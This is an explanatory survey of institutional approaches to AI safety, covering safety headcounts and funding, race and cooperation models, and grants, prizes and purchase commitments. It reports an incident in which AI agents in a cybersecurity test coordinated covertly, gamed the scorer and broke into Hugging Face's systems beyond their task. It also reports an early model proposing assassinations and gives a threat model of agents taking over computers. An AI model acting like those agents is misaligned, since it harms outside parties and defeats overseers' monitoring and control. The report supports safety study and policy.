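# Institutional and Organisational Approaches to AI Safety

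## What AI safety work is and what institutions could change about it

AI safety work is research and practice that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes training AI systems to behave as intended, studying how they work internally, testing them for dangerous abilities, monitoring them in use and securing them against theft. The companies that build AI do a good deal of this work, and universities, nonprofits, public institutes and start-ups do the rest. Institutional approaches to AI safety try to get more of this work done, or get it done sooner, by changing the conditions under which it happens: who pays the researchers, who is liable when a system causes harm, who may inspect a company, and who can delay a company's plans.

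A system's *capabilities* are what it can do, whether or not anybody wants it done. *Alignment* means getting the system to pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible to users, and then to refuse harmful requests. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes a tester who used the model before the second round of training. When the tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named some. Knowing who those people are and being able to draft a plan are capabilities. The second round of training, which is an example of safety work, targeted alignment, meaning whether the model would use those capabilities in a way OpenAI did not want.

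The same case shows that "what its developers or users intend" is ambiguous, because the two can conflict and the early model was doing just what its user asked. Guest and colleagues therefore define alignment relative to the developer, who normally limits what users can get. Alignment in this sense reduces misuse by customers and accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, but it does not protect against a developer with bad intentions.

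### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI model that takes many actions in a row on a computer by itself. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety laboratory.

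OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string as proof that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they found a shared internal service where they could leave notes for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

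Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the hidden strings without solving anything. They kept going because they expected the scorer to also check the record of each agent's work and reject any string that came from a shortcut. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. Hundreds of agents divided up the work of getting past it anyway, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results and passed on what they learned. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began as a search for clues to how the scorer worked, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the target lay outside their task.

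OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period. An agent first wrote a note to other agents on 12 May, during a training run. A team inside the company saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how much those exchanges mattered. Staff rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly two days later. By then the agents had taken a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and had gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

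The numbers in the METR account are more reliable than its explanation of the agents' goals. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to work through about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators warn that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the agreed questions left out how well its safeguards had worked and how training had produced the behaviour. The company could also remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

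The episode soon became an argument for legislation. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the US congressman Suhas Subramanyam objects that reporting such events is voluntary and calls for making it mandatory. Other developers had had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

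### Who does the work, and how much of it there is

Counts of the people who work on preventing such failures differ widely, mostly because they cover different jobs. The broadest headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are informed guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

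In that tally, four developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) have 90 technical safety researchers in total, and university groups have about 130. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50. Most of the others work at nonprofits such as METR (31) or at start-ups such as Goodfire (29), which studies what goes on inside trained models, a field called interpretability. The true numbers are probably higher. One reader of the analysis estimated that DeepMind's team had 40 or more people, rather than the 30 listed. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher.

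In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) found far more safety staff at the developers than the 2025 headcount did. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which relays Olson's count, roughly 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the 2025 headcount. Half a year of hiring is unlikely to explain that gap. The 2025 headcount covers only teams that do technical safety research full-time. The column does not define "safety", and its count may well include people who test products or enforce usage rules.

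Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the field's largest philanthropic funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments for technical safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders, whose totals add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because it relies on doubling what Longview Philanthropy, a large donor adviser, moved in the first half of the year, and on a guess at how much the new OpenAI Foundation will give to safety. Some money is also counted twice, because funders on the list give to one another.

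These sums exclude what developers spend on their own safety teams, as well as money from governments and investors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, records $159 million of public money for the UK institute and about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. It also reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That lead is hard to believe for the years since, because the dataset contains only about $335 million of itemised grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, and Coefficient Giving says it committed more than that in 2025 alone.

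*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort papers into safety and three other classes based on their titles and abstracts. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
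| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The share of papers counted as safety research depends on where one draws the line between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness, and on which papers one looks at. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports an older Georgetown University count, which used a much larger database and found a share of about 2% for 2017 to 2022, when the conference share never passed 1%. But the rise in the conference share is too steep for definitions to explain. Most of it comes from outside the specialised safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list.

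*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did a similar count for the developers and found the safety share of publications rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But it compares 59 OpenAI blog posts with 233 DeepMind papers and classifies them by title, so it is weak evidence of how the companies use their researchers' time.

AI systems now do some of the research too, and none of the headcounts include them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude devised methods for correcting bad behaviour in AI models. The company calls the results "early positive signals" but did not test whether the corrections last through extensive further training.

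### Four things an institution could change

Institutions can change four things for the people looking for new ideas in AI safety: effort (how much work goes into safety), direction (which problems that work addresses), adoption (how quickly developers adopt existing methods) and time (how long it takes for dangerous capabilities to arrive). A policy can change one of these without changing the others. Institutions cannot supply the missing ideas themselves, which is why some researchers think that no amount of organisation will solve alignment.

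AI safety work takes people, money and, increasingly, computing power. The three METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services in their six days. More funding does not immediately lead to more work. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, even though it has streamlined its procedures enough to approve $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Its commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026, while the number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year, according to the 2025 headcount.

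The choice of which safety work to fund matters because some of it would happen anyway. Guest and colleagues argue that companies already have a motive to pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful as well as safer, so a public grant for that work may only replace company money. They therefore recommend that governments and foundations prefer work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product, and avoid research whose findings speed up capabilities more than safeguards. On their view, more alignment can even leave the public worse off if it makes a system just safe enough that its developer gains by releasing it, while the public still bears more risk than the release is worth.

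The conference papers give a rough picture of the field's current direction. Since 2019, there have been 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. There have been only 9 on AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and 3 on biological risk. Some of this imbalance arises because each paper gets a single label and much safety research never goes to a conference. Still, a researcher who follows the conferences will see very little work on containing agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

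That attack mainly shows the need to adopt safety measures that are already known. OpenAI already had monitors, AI systems that read another model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. When it ran its latest monitors over the earlier training runs, they showed complex cheating and unauthorised messages becoming more common as training went on. Some of this is hindsight, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. But the changes it announced afterwards were tighter isolation, less internet access and more computing power for monitoring, and none of these required a new discovery. Neither did passing on what one team had seen in May. Adopting these measures would have contained the agents but not removed their tendency to cheat for a high score. This is an old problem that current models still have, and OpenAI itself cites an example from a decade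 ago.

Time is the most disputed of the four. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities, a policy known as pacing: AI now helps build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident has occurred. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one in that incident could be capable enough to take over computers across the whole internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act as coherent agents, so studying them would have revealed little about alignment. Today's models do show these behaviours, and he expects that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI gained a little extra time when it delayed its main training runs after the incident. Automated research makes the benefit of a slowdown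 harder to estimate, because delaying stronger models also delays stronger research assistants. The benefit therefore depends partly on how much safety research existing models can do.

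## Why competing developers underinvest in safety

OpenAI could have isolated its agents better before they attacked Hugging Face. A developer might leave such work undone partly because it pays the full cost of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a $100 million safety programme lowers the chance of an accident that would cost society $50 billion by one percentage point. The programme saves society $500 million in expectation, five times what it costs. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, the programme saves the developer just $50 million, and a company that considers only its own finances will decline it. The developer would break even if it bore 20%. The harm to everyone else is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity.

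Customers, courts and regulators can all give a developer more reason to invest in safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these pressures are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and even the developer may struggle to do so. Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers. A disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer can pay, which limits how well liability law can deter developers from taking risks.

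Competition makes the problem worse because precautions take time. Suppose the developer in the example bore 30% of the harm, so that the programme saved it $150 million. Without rivals, the developer would go ahead with the programme. But if the programme delays the launch enough to lower the developer's chance of winning a $2 billion market by five percentage points, the delay adds an expected cost of $100 million. The break-even share then rises from 20% to 40%, above the developer's 30%.

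Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalise drug companies for their failures. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) points to a more specific difference. A vaccine maker cannot profit from a vaccine until the authorities approve it, whereas an AI developer can usually release its product without approval.

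### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a mathematical model to examine how far competition could reduce safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum µ, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

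A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ = 1, dropping all precautions raises a team's score by as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

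In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level *s* and one lowers its own by a tiny ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, where its AI is now more likely to fail, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and at that point no team gains by changing its safety level alone. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win anyway and so loses less by lowering its safety, while the gain from doing so stays the same.

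Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
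| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is little when the race is close. But this is a poor argument for secrecy between companies, because most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capability. At the lower level of enmity, learning about rivals as well lowers the risk again. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing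 about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers can now test their own models, so the lower two rows of the table are more relevant.

### How much of the problem is the race

This model includes only the competing teams. They suffer fully from a disaster and still accept a 50% chance of one, so making a developer bear all the harm it causes would not be enough to make it careful.

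*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure separately the effects of competition for a prize and of the risk each company imposes on the others. In its model, three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe would destroy all three, and the company that arrives first tends to get a larger share of a commercial prize. If they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule held all three to the same level of research effort, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

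Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce risk before a company accepts it. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, which is 1.39 in the full race. Impatience alone would make a company refuse a delay that reduces this hazard by less than 0.0025. Because each company counts only its own third of the damage, the threshold triples to 0.0075. At racing speed, a month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.083, more than ten times the threshold, but the companies still refuse it. Gan attributes the rest of their reluctance to the contest for the prize.

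This inference is weaker than it looks. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to race at that speed. This attributes to the contest everything that impatience and the externality fail to explain. The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but the average over both orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the full race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. Even at 44%, the contest accounts for a large share of the gap.

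### When rivals can hold back

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful but each has a reason not to be. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 12. Each company earns more by being careless whatever the other does (12 instead of 10, or 4 instead of 0), so both end up with 4 instead of 10.

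Now suppose customers punish companies caught being careless, so that a company that is careless alone earns 8 instead of 12. Let *p* be the probability that the other company is careful. Being careful earns 10*p* on average and being careless earns 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so being careful earns more when *p* is above two thirds. If a careful company with a careless rival earns 2 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one half.

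This illustrates the five conditions that Askell and colleagues identify for cooperation. Companies are more likely to be careful when they

- trust one another to be careful,
- gain a lot if everyone is careful,
- lose little if they alone are careful,
- gain little by being careless while others are careful, and
- lose a lot if everyone is careless.

A company has more reason to trust a rival that has less to gain from betraying it. Repeated interaction should also help, because companies can build trust early and retaliate later if betrayed.

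*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what repeated interaction between firms can achieve. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

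Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the risk of racing as a single constant rate of disaster. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain mutual restraint, because either one does better by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pausing for a while. Between these values, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, if the rival then keeps racing.

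Secrecy makes restraint harder in the repeated game. If firms see each other's models only on release, a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the middle range of risk, restraint may therefore fail unless the delay before release is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about the effects of information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react. Companies that release new models every few months can react, so the repeated game seems to describe them better in this respect.

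### Penalties and voluntary commitments

Han and colleagues study when penalties for unsafe development help. In their model, pairs of teams race for a large prize. A safe team pays a small cost for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed *s*, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. Over time, teams copy the strategies of more successful teams.

Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 50% risk of disaster. Ignoring the small sums, two safe teams each earn half a prize in the time a safe race takes. Two unsafe teams finish faster but lose the prize half the time, so they average only 0.375 of a prize each over the same period. Both teams therefore do better when both are safe. But an unsafe team always beats a safe one and averages 0.75 of a prize, while the safe team gets nothing, so unsafe development spreads.

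This conflict exists when the risk of disaster lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33% and 78% in the example. Above 78%, safe development spreads without outside pressure. Below 33%, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. A penalty that slows every unsafe team can help in the middle range, but when the risk is low it prevents risk-taking that would benefit both teams, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by penalising only the races in the middle range, but it would rarely know the risk of a new technology in advance.

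Han and colleagues propose letting teams decide whether to pledge to be safe, and punishing only those who break a pledge. A team that is willing to pledge acts safely if its rival pledges too, and otherwise races, so unsafe teams that refuse to pledge cannot exploit it. Two teams that keep their pledges earn what two safe teams earn. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, this produces less unsafe development than penalties alone at most strengths of punishment. When the risk is low, teams do not pledge, so the scheme does not suppress risk-taking there. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the team that broke its pledge, the punishment does not stop some teams from pledging and then cheating.

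These results depend heavily on who gets hurt. *To regulate or not* (2019), in which the same group introduced the model, assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe team. "Over-regulation" therefore means that a rule leaves the racing teams worse off. At a 20% risk, for example, each team's expected payoff is 0.6 if both are unsafe and 0.5 if both are safe, so both would refuse to pledge. If the disaster also hit the public, their refusal could be very bad overall. The argument for optional pledges is good for failures that mainly hurt the developer but weak for the accident in the opening example.

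*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) reports that rewarding safe teams can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe.

### How safety advances can backfire

Safety research that makes a dangerous technology less dangerous can still raise the chance of disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model of two rival states that compete for a military or political advantage. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which again stands for enmity. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then use it safely.

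In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, the rivals can settle on not using it until they have mastered it. If its risk is below about 17%, they use it at every stage. A safety advance that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes disaster more likely overall, because the rivals stop waiting and this adds more risk than the advance removes, an effect called risk compensation. Once the risk is below 17%, further advances reduce the overall danger, since the rivals already use the powerful version at every stage.

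Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile rivals would deploy the powerful version anyway. The example also assumes that rivals settle on the safest behaviour they can sustain. If they were already reckless, a safety advance would reduce their caution less.

Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that faster safety progress makes restraint easier. The two models describe different kinds of progress. In Stafford and colleagues' example, research makes the reckless option less dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it lets firms grow faster while staying safe, so they gain less by racing ahead. A method that speeds up cautious development should therefore do more good than one that makes a dangerous system's risk just tolerable. This fits Guest and colleagues' concern that alignment can make a system just safe enough for its developer to release.

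Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. They find that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival, if losing would be very harmful to it and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Playing a simple game is very different from making decisions on a company's board, but the result suggests that helping one careful developer get far ahead could make its rivals less careful.

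### How well the assumptions hold

Developers would suffer from an AI disaster too, which weakens the externality argument, but every race model above already includes this. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster mainly harms whoever caused it, and their main results held. Companies also care about things other than money. Askell and colleagues find it implausible that companies are purely profit-driven and assume it only as a worst case, warning that treating them this way can help to make them so.

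A better objection is that safety can sell products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of Han and colleagues' model in which customers may find out that a team ignored precautions and then refuse its product. If customers are likely enough to do so, ignoring precautions is no longer worthwhile. But the team loses only sales made during the race, which deters it little when the prize for finishing first is much larger. Customers also have to notice the problem, and while they will notice an assistant that ignores instructions, they probably won't notice one that would behave badly only in rare circumstances.

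Some kinds of safety may also improve without special effort. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that more capable models will probably do better on safety benchmarks that closely track general capability, while other safety problems get worse or appear only in larger models. Underinvestment should therefore be greatest in the kinds of safety that neither improve the product nor improve with capability, such as containing a misaligned model. Some developers hope for a "race to the top", in which good safety practice puts pressure on rivals to match it. This is most plausible for the kinds of safety that customers can see.

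The models also simplify what the companies are competing for. Armstrong and colleagues give each team one capability score and the race one finish line. Real companies compete in many markets, and one that is behind in coding may lead in robotics, so a company that delays does not necessarily lose everything. Askell and colleagues add that coming second is sometimes an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. Both points suggest less pressure to cut corners than the models predict. But the ability to do AI research may matter more than other abilities. In Gan's model, better AI speeds up AI research itself, so a lead there could carry over to the rest.

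### What an institution would have to change

If externalities are the only cause of underinvestment, an institution has to correct it by raising the developer's share of the harm or lowering the price of precautions. In the opening example, a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million would be enough to secure the $500 million benefit, even if the developer's share stayed at 10%.

If the contest is the larger problem, institutions have to make winning matter less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, mergers between teams, agreements on common aims, and steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little. Gan's model supports a speed limit that binds every company. If only one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to it. Making all three companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the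 risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than the common limit achieves. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the coordinated pace. Real releases are late and partial, and foreign rivals can read them too, so publication is a poor substitute for a limit.

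Askell and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh both argue that an institution should give rivals reasons to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's unreleased models, who would reveal a secret acceleration before it became a lasting lead. If the risk to firms is so low that they prefer to race, this visibility will not restrain them unless someone first changes the payoffs. Han and colleagues would have the institution enforce companies' promises. This requires less knowledge of the risk than penalising all unsafe work, but it does not cover companies that decline to make a promise.

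Stafford and colleagues suggest that those who fund and publish safety research sometimes wait to share an advance until it lowers the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of a system safer so that rivals choose it instead. Waiting is hard to justify when developers are already deploying their most powerful systems, because the delay leaves those systems more dangerous without keeping developers from deploying them. Making less powerful versions safer does not have this drawback.

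## Buying safety research through grants, prizes, purchase commitments and safety companies

A subsidy can get developers or outside researchers to do safety work that would otherwise be unprofitable. The funder can pay for effort or for results. A grant pays researchers in advance to work on a problem, while a prize pays whoever solves it. An advance market commitment, which also pays for results, is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a set specification.

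Grants, prizes and advance market commitments differ in who loses money when research fails. With a grant, the funder bears the loss, while with a prize, every team that does not win goes unpaid. A company working towards an advance market commitment takes the risk that its product fails, but the funder removes much of the risk that a working product finds no buyers at a decent price.

Suppose a project to build a safety tool costs $2 million and has a 25% chance of success. A funder that gives grants to four independent teams spends $8 million and has a 68% chance of getting at least one working tool. If it offers a single prize instead, each of the four teams has a 17% chance of winning, so the prize must be about $11.7 million for them to break even. The funder pays out only 68% of the time, so it still spends $8 million on average.

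The prize works better if the teams know more about their chances than the funder does, because teams with weak ideas have a reason not to enter. But each team must first raise $2 million that it will probably lose. A start-up with investors may be able to do this, but most university groups cannot. The funder must also define success before the work starts.

### Grants

Funders of AI safety research have mostly used grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the larger Alignment Project with money from governments, foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

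| Programme | Announced | Total | Projects | Average grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | February 2025 | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | December 2025 | over $5 million | 11 | over $450,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | February 2026 | £27 million | 60 | £450,000 |

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff judged each one on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. Staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board chose the winners, many of whom came from outside the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and information would lead AI systems to behave well. A Stanford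 group is testing a training method whose outcome is easier to predict.

In its first round, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself and paid them to develop tests of models' capabilities and risks. It chose the second round's grants competitively from over 100 proposals. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the winning projects include a monitor for agents that scheme and a detector for proteins that mimic biological threats. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants about a year later. Between those dates, the organisation that managed the fund closed.

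Grant programmes can also stop. The UK institute said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A university group that has to plan several years ahead cannot easily hire people when the funding call may not be repeated.

It is too early to know what most of these projects will find. Publication counts at least suggest that philanthropic money can produce researchers and papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 48 conference papers led by MATS, a fellowship programme that trains new safety researchers, and 42 led by Google DeepMind. But a funder that rewards publication counts may get many papers of little use. Schmidt Sciences has become stricter about what it funds. Its 2026 call offered grants of $5 million or more for ambitious work, and it says that one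 common reason for rejecting a proposal is the lack of a credible argument that a proposed test measures what matters.

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) proposes a much larger, government-backed Global Alignment Fund. Fox estimates that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. If eleven countries with AI safety institutes added 1% of their public research budgets, this spending would rise almost tenfold. Fox accepts that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable, but thinks governments would learn something important even from a large effort that failed. The amount of money matters less now than in early 2025, because philanthropic funding has since grown faster than the number of researchers.

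### Prizes

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to make a model honestly report what it knows. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show. If someone replaces the camera's feed with a convincing fake, the model may detect the switch when the people watching cannot. A model trained on human judgements might learn to report what it knows or to report what those people would believe, and its answers would be the same either way in every case people can check.

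Under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants had to propose a way of training the model to be honest, and the organisers looked for a situation in which the method would fail. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample published so far, even if the organisers could then think of a new one. A new and especially promising idea could earn $50,000. The organisers admitted that the rules were not fully precise and said they would make awards at their own discretion.

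The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and reports awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the problem remained open. But one of the contest's main aims was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute, and for less than one average grant it got dozens of people to produce work that the organisers thought worth rewarding. The average prize was about $7,800, which may pay for some weeks of thought but not for a laboratory, so small prizes like these suit problems that a person can work on with pen and paper.

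### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-studied advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. One vaccine already existed, but it was expensive and did not cover all the strains common in those countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the scheme, which they had helped to design. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched it in 2009. It worked as follows:

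1. A manufacturer with a suitable vaccine signed a ten-year contract to supply a certain number of doses a year for no more than $3.50 each.
2. That number determined its share of the $1.5 billion. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million secured 15%, or $225 million.
3. The fund added $3.50 to the price of the early doses, so the company received $7.00 for each. At that rate, $225 million lasts for about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in the contract.
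4. The company then had to supply the remaining doses at $3.50 or less.

The promise has to be binding because once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of production. A company that expects this will build too little, or nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Tying the money to yearly capacity matters too, because if the fund had only paid a bonus per dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and collected the whole $1.5 billion slowly.

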